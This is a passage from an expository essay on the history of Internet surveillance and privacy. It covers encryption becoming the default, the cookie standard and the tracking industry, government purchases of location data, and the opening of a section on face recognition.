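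The IETF reacted quickly, holding a crowded session on surveillance in Vancouver in November 2013. Early in 2014, 150 engineers attended a workshop in London. Members then exchanged more than 1,000 emails about a short policy document, which the IETF published in May. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, indiscriminate gathering of content or metadata, including by tapping lines, measuring the size and timing of packets, or subverting keys. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that defeats the intentions of people who are communicating, without their agreement. The watcher's motive makes no difference, because a criminal can use the same method as a benevolent agency.

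The policy required anyone proposing a standard to be able to explain, if asked, how they had considered such monitoring. It aimed to make monitoring more expensive or easier to detect, but did not promise to prevent it. The IETF doesn't control what companies build or install, as Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged, so other organisations had to put encryption into use.

### How encryption became the default

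**Free certificates.** To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate of the kind Kohnfelder proposed, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. Authorities used to charge for certificates, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. The process was "fairly expensive and a really annoying" one, as *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* puts it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issued its first certificate in September 2015, charges nothing and leaves the work to software:

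1. A program on the site's server requests a certificate for, say, example.org.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code for the program to place at a particular address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up that address. If the code is there, the program's owner must control the site.
4. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate. The program installs it, and repeats the process before it expires.

This check establishes who controls a site but not whether they are honest, so a fraudster can get a certificate for a fraudulent site. The project still grew very fast, issuing its millionth certificate in March 2016, a million a day by September 2018, and often ten million a day by late 2025 (quoted in Willison (2025)). In 2025 the number of websites it served rose from 492 million to 762 million, according to the annual report of its parent organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG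 (2025)).

The founders began work in 2012, before anyone outside the intelligence agencies had seen Snowden's documents, so the disclosures did not cause the project. Badii seems about right that the disclosures helped remove some technical hesitations sooner but do not explain every improvement that followed.

**Browser warnings.** Free certificates did not protect visitors to sites whose owners saw no reason to get one. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "Not Secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people overlook the label and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Since the autumn of 2026, Chrome has by default asked users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. They can still continue to the site or turn the warnings off.

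Google could not have turned on warnings for unencrypted sites by default much earlier, because they would have interrupted Chrome users too often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median user in a trial saw fewer than one warning a week because so few unencrypted sites were left. *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (Android Authority, 2025) notes that other browsers already offered similar modes, but that Chrome's scale made its default significant.

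HTTPS encrypts traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The IETF started work on a new version, TLS 1.3, in 2014 and published it in 2018. Under the old version, the site sent its certificate, which contains its name, unencrypted. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate and drops several older methods that attackers had learned to exploit. It also requires the two machines to agree on a fresh key when they first connect, using a descendant of Diffie and Hellman's exchange. As a result, someone who records the traffic and later steals the site's permanent key still cannot read what they recorded.

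Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory. These lookups used to travel as readable text. Newer standards encrypt them, though the company that answers them still learns which sites people visit. According to Stephen Farrell, one of the IETF's security directors in 2013, most email travelled between mail servers unencrypted that year, but by 2023 more than 90 per cent was encrypted on that journey.

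**End-to-end encrypted messaging.** TLS protects a message on its way to a company's server, where the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles the message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company relays text it cannot read. WhatsApp finished introducing this for its billion users in April 2016, using a protocol from the makers of Signal, a smaller app. Its sister service Messenger began making it the default for personal chats in December 2023. Both apps handle the encryption keys automatically.

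### How much of the web is encrypted

The best figures come from browsers, which measure the share of page loads that use HTTPS, not the share of all Internet data or of all websites. Neither of the two main series covers the years before 2013, when the web, as Farrell recalls, was largely unencrypted.

| When | Chrome | Firefox, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to early 2016 | About 30–45% | 39% |
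| About 2020 | About 95–99% | About 80% |
| Late 2025 | Little changed since 2020 | About 80% |

According to Let's Encrypt, the Firefox share was below 30 per cent before it began to climb, and the American share is close to 95 per cent. The two browsers have different users, so the figures of 80 and 95 per cent can both be right. Both rose steeply for about five years and have changed very little since.

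Many of the remaining page loads without HTTPS in Chrome's figures come from private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. In October 2025, 84 per cent of page loads on Linux used HTTPS, but Thompson and colleagues found that the share rose to nearly 97 per cent when they counted only public sites. On Windows it rose from 95 to 98 per cent.

### What a network operator can see

In 2010, a page about HIV treatment on a hospital's website was probably unencrypted, so the internet provider of someone reading it at home could see both the site they visited and what they read. HTTPS now hides the most revealing parts of such a visit.

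| | 2010, without encryption | 2026, with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical addresses of the reader and the server | Visible | Visible |
| Name of the site | Visible | Usually visible |
| Which page | Visible | Hidden |
| Text of the page | Visible, and open to alteration | Hidden |
| Time of the visit | Visible | Visible |
| Amount of data | Visible | Visible |

The site's name can leak twice, once in the DNS lookup and again when the browser sends it to the server to set up the connection. Encrypted DNS closes the first leak. Encrypted Client Hello, an extension to TLS, closes the second, but both the browser and the site have to support it. Even then, the server's IP address can reveal the site, unless a hosting company uses the same address for many sites.

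How much a site's name reveals depends on the site. The name of a charity for people with HIV may reveal that a visitor has HIV, while a large hospital's name reveals little about a visitor's health. A determined operator could still try to guess which of the hospital's pages someone read by opening each page, noting how much data it sends, and looking for a match in the visitor's traffic. This works less well on pages that change often.

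In the fourth essay in *Ten Years After*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wants engineers to worry more about metadata. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said, "We kill people based on metadata." But Bellovin warns that hiding metadata usually means trusting somebody else. Someone who visits a hospital's website through a virtual private network, for example, hides the hospital's name from the Internet provider but reveals it to the company that runs the network.

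### Why this retrofit went so far

The Internet's original design let people add encryption without replacing its core. Decisions about adding it were up to a few browser makers, a new certificate authority, and the companies that run the largest sites and hosting services. Together they could change what hundreds of millions of people used without asking them to do anything.

Encryption was also easy and inexpensive for each site to adopt, and the exceptions suggest how much this mattered. A public site can get a free certificate within minutes, and nearly all public sites now use HTTPS. Connections to home routers and office intranets stayed unencrypted. Certificates for them are still awkward to get, because thousands of networks use the same address, such as 192.168.0.1, and no authority can say who owns it.

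Compatibility with old software also helped. Most existing browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start because an established authority had vouched for it. Some network equipment dropped connections labeled with an unfamiliar version of TLS, so the designers made TLS 1.3 connections look like TLS 1.2 to that equipment.

The big web companies' motives probably mattered as much as any of these factors. Encryption protected them from agencies that tapped their cables and from Internet providers that inserted advertisements into other people's pages, but it still let them read their customers' data. Few powerful businesses had to give up anything valuable. The main losers were network operators and security firms that wanted to inspect traffic, and Farrell says many of the people who objected at first later worked out how to adjust.

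Free certificates came close to testing what happens when a safeguard is offered at no cost. Most site owners took one, which suggests that they had been indifferent to encryption rather than opposed to it. Google's engineers found much the same among sites that were slow to adopt HTTPS. For many of them, switching was not unusually hard, but it "simply has not received attention".

### Replacing weak encryption

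In his 2023 essay, Bellovin also warned that encryption needs maintenance, because a key length that is safe today may not be safe in ten years. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged a much faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand even quantum computers.

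Google acted the next day. Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 for any site whose certificate depends on an authority with a P-256 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). P-256 is a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a relative of the Diffie–Hellman method. Hurst (2026) calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired certificates comes from such an authority, though nearly all of these will expire before the deadline. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date.

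It is unclear whether anyone has broken P-256. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Martin (2026) notes that the company may simply have been following the NSA's approved list, which has excluded P-256 since 2015.

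The episode shows the strength of central control. A few people at Google can give the whole web about three months to replace a weak component, and automatic renewal makes that deadline realistic. But a new certificate cannot protect traffic already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can, so some of today's secrets may stay secret for only a few more years.

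### Government demands for access

A company that cannot read its customers' data cannot hand it over in readable form, even under a court order. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to keep or build a means of access. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that February. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had dropped its demand, but in the autumn newspapers reported that officials had issued a second notice covering only British users.

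For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny any of this. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, ruled that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

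The government argues that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be able to operate beyond the law. It says that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online data should be no different. It also says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had. That is a fair point about iCloud, since Apple holds the keys to most files of customers who never turned the feature on. Default encryption also makes police wiretaps less effective. The IETF noted in 2000 that wiretaps worked best on people who took no precautions, and such people now get strong encryption automatically.

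But the comparison with a house search is weaker than it seems, because a warrant lets officers into one home without requiring builders to keep a copy of every customer's key. Anyone who steals or demands stored keys can use them too. Carriers faced a similar problem when the Salt Typhoon hackers reached their wiretap systems. And although a judge may approve each later request for data, Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection affected every British customer who wanted it.

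Elsewhere the main justification is child protection. In November 2025, European governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages from their version of a child-abuse bill. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley had the STOP CSAM Act added to the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill. The act would expose online services to more lawsuits over child sexual abuse material, and a company that cannot read messages would find it hard to prove that it had taken care. On 4 December, with a vote likely the following week, *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) called the bill a threat to anyone who uses encrypted messaging.

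Police and spies can get around encryption because a message has to be readable on the phone that displays it. Spyware on that phone can copy everything the owner sees. Hacking phones one at a time costs more than copying traffic from a cable, so it suits targeted investigation better than mass surveillance. It also gives agencies the motive Anderson described for keeping software flaws secret.

Schneier wrote in 2023 that engineers had done a lot to secure the Internet but that the government "didn't do its part", and that its legal powers were not restricted in any way. The claim about legal powers goes too far, because Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. His view of the NSA's appetite for surveillance is better supported, given how much the number of Section 702 targets has grown since.

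### Data that companies hold

The 2014 policy named commercial monitoring as a possible attack, alongside spying by governments and criminals. Yet Farrell, who co-wrote it, thinks engineers have been much less successful at limiting surveillance by companies than by the NSA. Part of the reason is technical. A hospital's page can contain an advertising company's code, which may report over an encrypted connection what the visitor is reading, and no Internet protocol can stop the advertiser from sharing that information afterwards. Another reason, according to Farrell, is that engineers were angry about the NSA but are much less annoyed by legal surveillance by the companies that employ so many of them. He expected regulators, rather than the leaders of Internet bodies, to try to force better behaviour.

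## Cookies, online advertising and the trade in personal data

An advertising company with code on a hospital's page can usually recognise a returning reader by a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores. In 1996 a few engineers realised that companies could use cookies to follow people from site to site. They specified in an Internet standard that browsers should block this tracking by default, but the makers of the two main browsers ignored that rule.

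### Why Netscape added cookies

Under HTTP, the web's basic protocol, each click sends a new request with nothing to link it to earlier ones. An online shop that relied on HTTP alone would lose track of a customer's basket between one page and the next. Some developers stored the basket in the page's address, but then pressing the Back button could remove items, and customers could edit the address. Others tried to recognise customers by their computers' numerical addresses, which may change with each connection or be shared by a whole office.

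Netscape added cookies to a test version of its browser in September 1994 to meet a customer's need. Kristol, the Bell Labs engineer who led the work on a standard for cookies, recounts their history in *HTTP Cookies* (2001). Lou Montulli of Netscape designed the mechanism, in which a server sends the browser some text, such as a customer number, and the browser returns it with later requests to the same server. This is fairly harmless when a single shop does it, but many web pages include material from several companies' servers.

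Suppose a woman reads a newspaper's website on Monday and a clinic's page about depression on Thursday. Both sites sell advertising space through a company at ads.example.

1. The newspaper's page tells her browser to fetch a picture from ads.example. The browser's request includes the address of the article she is reading.
2. With the picture, ads.example sends a cookie containing the number 7431, which the browser stores. This is a third-party cookie, because it comes from a company other than the site she chose to visit.
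3. On Thursday the clinic's page also includes an advertisement from ads.example. This time the browser's request contains both the number 7431 and the address of the page about depression.
4. The advertising company adds that page to its record for 7431, beside the newspaper article. The newspaper and the clinic have told each other nothing.

The record does not yet include her name, but the advertising company can add it if she buys something from a shop that passes on her details. If her browser had refused the cookie on Monday, Thursday's request would have arrived without an identifying number.

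### The default in RFC 2109

The IETF set up a small group on the subject in December 1995, led by Kristol and including Montulli. The group could have chosen either of two designs that were more private than Netscape's cookies. Brian Behlendorf, a web developer, had proposed that the browser create its own number, under the user's control, and keep it only until the user closed the program. Kristol's design would have returned information only to the exact server that sent it. The group chose Netscape's cookies because they were already in wide use, about 15 months after their release.

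Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of the group, worked out that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles of people's reading. His reasoning was theoretical, since the group was barely aware of advertising networks. DoubleClick, which became one of the largest, was incorporated only in January 1996. Holtman persuaded his colleagues that Europeans in particular would object. A European directive of October 1995 already called for informed consent before anyone collected personal data. In its draft of February 1996, the group said that browsers must refuse third-party cookies. Browsers could offer a setting to allow them, but it had to be off by default.

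The text of the cookie standard was essentially finished after seven months, but the IETF took another seven to publish it, as RFC 2109, in February 1997. By then Microsoft's Internet Explorer had become a serious competitor to Netscape, and advertising networks had built businesses on third-party cookies. The networks felt ambushed because, although the process had been open to anyone, they had not known about it. Kristol concedes that the engineers perhaps should have told them.

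Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick objected that the default was "basically equivalent to not allowing them at all", because 99 per cent of people would see no reason to change it. Yaron Goland of Microsoft worried about small sites that depended on advertising. Supporters of the default answered that advertising networks could still deliver advertisements and would merely know less about who saw them. Merriman was probably right about people's habits. A web-measurement firm later found that users rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in more than a billion page views.

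Netscape let users refuse third-party cookies, but both it and Microsoft left them on by default. Kristol was not surprised, because both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses, many of which wanted targeted advertising. Internet Explorer also misread cookies in the new format, which was an obstacle to adopting the full standard, but either company could have turned third-party cookies off by default without changing the format. A revised standard in October 2000 still called for them to be off by default, and the main vendors largely ignored it too. In 2011 the IETF replaced it with a description of how browsers actually handled cookies, and left the treatment of third-party cookies to browser makers.

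The information problem therefore explains very little. Holtman described the misuse within weeks of DoubleClick's founding, and the safeguard was a single setting. The IETF could not compel anyone to adopt it, and the two companies that could have adopted it had customers who preferred the cookies.

Journalists and others sometimes asked Kristol whether he knew of any real privacy violations, and at first he had to say no. Then DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held named records of people's catalogue purchases. In January 2000 it emerged that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 Internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell them. After a public outcry, the company postponed its plan to combine names with browsing records.

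### The Federal Trade Commission changes course

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, held workshops on online privacy in 1996 and 1997 and then gave the industry time to regulate itself. By May 2000 it had decided that self-regulation was not enough. Its survey of busy commercial sites found that only a fifth of those collecting personal data even partly met four standards based on the fair information principles of 1973. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

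That July they also asked for legislation on advertising networks, though they praised a code of conduct the networks had written. The code let people opt out of tracking by accepting a special cookie. Anyone who later cleared their cookies, perhaps to protect their privacy, deleted the opt-out too.

In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for a general privacy law and promised to spend more on enforcing existing laws. These mostly allowed the FTC to act when a company broke its own privacy promises, so companies could limit their legal risk by promising little. The commission asked Congress for a general privacy law again in 2012, but Congress had not passed one by the spring of 2026.

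### European consent banners

In 2002, European law gave people a right to refuse cookies. A 2009 amendment required sites to get consent before setting cookies, except those a service needs, such as one that keeps track of a shopping basket. Many sites announced that anyone who kept reading had consented. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, required consent to be given by a clear affirmative act, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box did not count as consent.

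Sites responded with banners designed to win consent. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites in 2020 and found that 11.8 per cent met the law's minimum requirements as the researchers read them. They also ran an experiment in which removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That experiment had only 40 participants, but Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) also found that design affected consent when they tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party tracking if sites left every box empty, as the researchers thought the law required. Merriman had understood the power of defaults, and the German study suggests that hardly anyone wants tracking enough to turn it on.

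The rules did reduce tracking. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that collected data from travel websites, and found that it could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers after the regulation took effect, but could follow the rest for longer. People who cared about privacy had previously deleted their cookies, so each of them looked like a series of new visitors. Once they could refuse tracking outright, they disappeared from the data. The remaining data was cleaner, and advertisers paid more for each person they could still see.

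At the start of 2022, the French data-protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Google soon added a "Reject all" button across Europe. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that sites respect a refusal for six months and eventually follow a preference set once in the browser. This would return the choice to the browser, where the IETF had put it in 1997.

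### Safari, Firefox and the iPhone

Apple's Safari restricted third-party cookies from its launch in 2003, but the restriction had gaps. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had bypassed the restriction after telling Safari users they were protected. Mozilla planned similar limits for Firefox in 2013 but shelved them after advertisers protested.

Another attempt, Do Not Track, had the browser send each site a request not to track the user. It worked only if the sites chose to comply. When Microsoft turned the request on by default in 2012, advertising groups said they did not have to honour it because users had not chosen it themselves.

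Blocking worked better. Firefox began refusing cookies from known trackers by default in September 2019, and since 2022 it has kept a separate store of cookies for each site, so an advertising company sees a different number on each one. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020, 23 years after RFC 2109. Readers had little to lose from this. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Browsing without Third-Party Cookies*, loaded 10,000 leading websites with and without the cookies and found no substantial difference in layout, text or images. (They compared how pages looked, so the study would not catch every broken login.)

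Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that companies used to connect a person's activity in different apps. Apps could once read it freely, but since April 2021 they have had to ask permission first. Most people refuse. In February 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year.

Apple could afford these safeguards more easily than Google or Meta because it makes most of its money from devices. But Apple also sells advertising, and in March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million, partly because the permission system was stricter for other companies' apps than for Apple's own.

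### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

Chrome accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing, and most of Google's revenue comes from advertising. According to *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024), the company stalled before announcing in January 2020 that it, too, would end support for third-party cookies.

| Date | Google's decision |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years |
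| June 2021 | Postpone removal to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Postpone it to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Block the cookies for 1 per cent of users, as a test |
| April 2024 | Postpone removal to early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep the cookies, but ask every user to choose |
| April 2025 | Drop the plan to ask |
| October 2025 | Retire most of the replacement technology |

Google wanted to replace the cookies before removing them. Justin Schuh, then Chrome's engineering director, argued in 2020 that "blunt approaches to cookies" encourage "opaque techniques", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. One such technique is fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its combination of screen size, fonts and other settings. Users cannot delete a fingerprint as easily as a cookie. The argument served Google's interests but had some merit, as Google's own conduct towards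 Safari users had shown.

The replacements, called the Privacy Sandbox, moved some of the work of targeting into the browser. With one of them, Topics, Chrome would pick out a subject such as fitness from a person's browsing each week and share it with the sites they visited. A site could then advertise running shoes without learning which pages had suggested the interest. According to Fortune (2024), the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought this still allowed unacceptable tracking, and the British privacy regulator found weaknesses in the technology.

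Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had a different objection. Google's advertising rivals recognise people across sites mainly through third-party cookies. The CMA feared that Google would take this ability away from them while keeping it for itself, and would move important parts of the advertising market into a browser nobody else could inspect (CMA, 2025). In February 2022 Google gave binding commitments not to favour its own advertising business and to let the CMA oversee the design.

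The other difficulty was lost income for websites. Google and 24 other companies tested the new tools between November 2023 and June 2024. According to a CMA finding quoted by PPC Land, a trade publication, publishers earned about 30 per cent less from each advertisement shown without third-party cookies, even with the Sandbox available. Earlier estimates varied widely. In 2019, Google's own experiment found an average loss of 52 per cent for large publishers, while the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a cookie raised one media company's revenue from an advertisement by only about 4 per cent.

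The 30 per cent figure is the most relevant to Google's plan, but it probably overstates what publishers would have lost if Google had removed the cookies for all Chrome users. During the tests, advertisers could shift their spending to the many Chrome users who still had cookies. If no users had kept them, advertisers would have spent some of that money on users without cookies.

In July 2024 Google gave up on removing the cookies. EPIC, a privacy group, reported that the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards and had worked with Google on the project, called this an "unfortunate climb-down". Advertising companies were delighted, but all 15 respondents to the CMA's later consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments, mostly because they feared that it might change its mind again. The CMA released it on 17 October 2025. The same day, *Update on Plans for Privacy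 Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire ten of the tools, citing low adoption. Few sites had reason to invest in a replacement while the cookies still worked.

The same safeguard would have inconvenienced a few young companies in 1997, but by 2024 it threatened publishers' income and risked strengthening a dominant firm. A competition regulator therefore had good reason to slow it down. This closely fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment, except that people understood the harm from the start.

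### From advertisers to data brokers

Data brokers predate the web and have long used public records, warranty cards and shops' loyalty schemes. Online advertising gave them browsing histories and, once people carried smartphones, precise location data.

Brokers get phone locations in two main ways. A developer can put a broker's code into an app, which then reports the phone's position. Brokers can also collect locations from advertising auctions. When someone opens a free weather app, an exchange offers the advertising space to many companies at once and may send each of them the phone's advertising identifier and location, though only one company wins the auction. In December 2024 the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting and keeping data from auctions, including those it had not won.

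The house where a phone is kept at night and the office where it is kept during the day are usually enough to identify its owner. Brokers still often describe such data as anonymous because it is filed under an identifier rather than a name. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercial data to connect a senior American priest's phone with a gay dating app, and he resigned.

The browser default of 1997 would not have prevented this, because apps do not need cookies to report a location. It might have made it harder to build an advertising market in which tracking is normal, though that is a guess.

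### Carpenter and the purchase of location data

In 2011 the FBI was investigating armed robberies of electronics shops around Detroit. It obtained 127 days of phone company records showing which masts a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, had connected to with his phone, which gave 12,898 location points. Investigators had a court order, but it required less evidence than the probable cause needed for a warrant. Under court decisions from the 1970s, people generally lost Fourth Amendment protection for information they had given to a company, such as a bank.

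In June 2018, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in Carpenter v. United States that the government generally needs a warrant to demand phone location records from wireless carriers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that these records give a detailed history of someone's life, and that people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on. The majority called its decision narrow and did not discuss government purchases of similar data.

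Federal agencies have maintained that they need no warrant to buy data that anyone else can buy. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists several such purchases by the armed forces. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it received phone location data in bulk, including data from devices in the United States. It told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for purchased data. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that one company sold local police a phone-tracking service for as little as $7,500 a year.

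The FBI's director told Wyden in March 2023 that the Bureau had bought location data in the past but was not doing so at the time. In March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, said the purchases had resumed, according to This Week in Security's *Lawmakers seek to close loophole*. According to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations*, the FBI has not disclosed how often it buys the data or from whom, and no court has tested the practice.

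The government's legal position has some basis. In Carpenter, the government compelled a phone company to hand over location records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. App users also usually tap a button to share their location, while Carpenter could avoid creating records only by switching off his phone. But the tap is weak evidence of consent to police tracking, because people who share their location to see a weather forecast seldom know that anyone will sell it. The records can also be more precise than those in Carpenter's case and cover millions of people who aren't suspected of any crime.

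Some of the best evidence against treating data purchases as routine comes from ODNI (2022), a secret review by outside advisers for the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, which released it in 2023. The advisers found that the data had clear intelligence value, but warned that it now included information about nearly everyone of a kind that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, "only through targeted (and predicated) collection", which is aimed at someone for a stated reason. Agencies still handled the data under rules written for public information such as newspapers. The advisers' first recommendation was that the 18 intelligence agencies find out what they were buying, since earlier attempts to list the purchases had failed.

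ODNI published a framework for such purchases in May 2024. A year later it was planning a single portal through which agencies could use commercial data, because too many sellers were offering too much of it, according to contract documents reported by The Intercept (2025). In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the agencies' purchases, with figures on sensitive data and spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, welcomes the statistics but objects that federal law enforcement publishes nothing equivalent.

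That gap matters most for immigration enforcement. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* accuses immigration and border agencies of using purchased data against people in the country illegally and against American citizens who protest the agencies. The piece is commentary by a libertarian think tank, and outsiders cannot easily measure how common the practice is without published records.

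European consent rules have not ended the trade in personal data either. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) finds that European governments increasingly buy commercial data for policing, defence and national security. German journalists had already shown that they could easily obtain 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers.

### Legislation in 2026

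In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have barred agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The Senate never voted on it. Members of both parties revived the idea in March 2026 in the Government Surveillance Reform Act. According to the Brennan Center (2026), agencies could still get the information under this and similar bills with a warrant, court order or subpoena, whichever the law required.

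Civil-liberties groups urged Congress not to renew Section 702 without closing what they call the data-broker loophole, Criminal Legal News reported. The renewal was still unsettled in early December. The groups often cite 80 per cent public support for a warrant rule. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* traces that figure to a 2023 YouGov poll, which predates the current dispute.

Opponents ask why the government should be unable to buy what a private company can. The Brennan Center answers that Congress should regulate the private market too, but can restrict the government first. Unlike a company, the government can arrest and deport people, which is a good reason to hold it to a stricter rule. Still, a ban only on government purchases would leave the same records on sale to everyone else.

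Some of those buyers are abroad. In 2024, Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Yet 33 brokers reported to California that in 2025 they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or companies tied to those countries, according to EPIC's *Closing the Front Door* (2026). The filings do not establish that the transfers were illegal, because California's definition of personal data is broader than the federal ban's.

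Regulators have had more success with telephone companies. Techdirt's *location data* page reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the Federal Communications Commission, which had sought to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. Brokers that get their data from apps fall outside the commission's rules. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many of these brokers like credit bureaus, which may sell reports only for approved purposes. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

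Two states have gone further. Montana passed a law in 2025 that stops its police and other agencies from buying sensitive data that they would need a warrant to demand. In January 2026 California opened a website where residents can send one request telling every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing the requests that August. Brokers may still collect data until a resident asks them to stop, the same opt-out default that DoubleClick wanted in 1997.

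## Face recognition and number-plate cameras

People can delete a cookie or leave a phone at home, but they cannot easily change their faces, and the law requires drivers to display a number plate. *Flock is different*, from Coin Center, a think tank that mostly works on cryptocurrency, concludes that only legal protection could let drivers avoid plate-reading cameras. American police adopted both these cameras and face recognition before most states had rules for either.

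### The polygraph and the fingerprint

In *We've Been Here Before*, historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser compare face recognition with two older police technologies, one of which is the polygraph. In spring 1921, John Larson, who worked with the police in Berkeley, California, tested a machine that recorded blood pressure as a continuous line. He was looking for a diamond thief among the ninety women in a boarding house. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply during questioning, and she confessed after several more days of interrogation. Newspapers renamed the machine the "lie detector". Berkeley's police chief liked it because it made policing look scientific, though nobody had shown that it worked. The Policing Project's *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers* note that there is still no universal bodily sign of lying.

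Judges were more careful. In 1922 a court refused to hear a lie-detector result in favour of James Frye, who said his murder confession was coerced. The case led to a rule that scientists must generally accept a new method before a court can rely on it. No such rule applied to employers, and in 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year. It found "only limited scientific evidence" for the polygraph's validity. Congress banned most private employers from using the polygraph in 1988, which was 67 years after Larson's diamond case. The ban exempted the government, which still uses the polygraph for security clearances.

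Fingerprinting still fails sometimes, despite decades of expert review, training and standardisation. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings and jailed him for two weeks. Several expert panels then re-examined the science, and examiners got new procedures and training.

Aidinoff and Kaiser place face recognition closer to the polygraph because it spread despite well-documented flaws, and mostly outside the courtroom. Detectives usually treat a match as a lead and then look for other evidence to show a jury, so a judge may never examine the software. They write that thousands of American police forces can buy it "subject to no regulation, standardization, or oversight". This is slightly overstated, since San Francisco banned its own police from using it in 2019 and several states have set limits. The comparison with the polygraph also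 fits the politics of face recognition better than the science. A polygraph measures stress, which is poor evidence of lying, whereas face recognition tests whether two photographs show the same person, a question with a correct answer that computers have become very good at finding.

### How a face search works

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains the method. Engineers train a neural network on millions of photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of one person get a high similarity score and pictures of different people get a low one. Police can then use it to search a gallery, which is a collection of photographs with names attached:

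1. The software turns the face in a new image into a list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with the list for each photograph in the gallery and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
3. If a score is above a chosen cutoff, the software reports a match.

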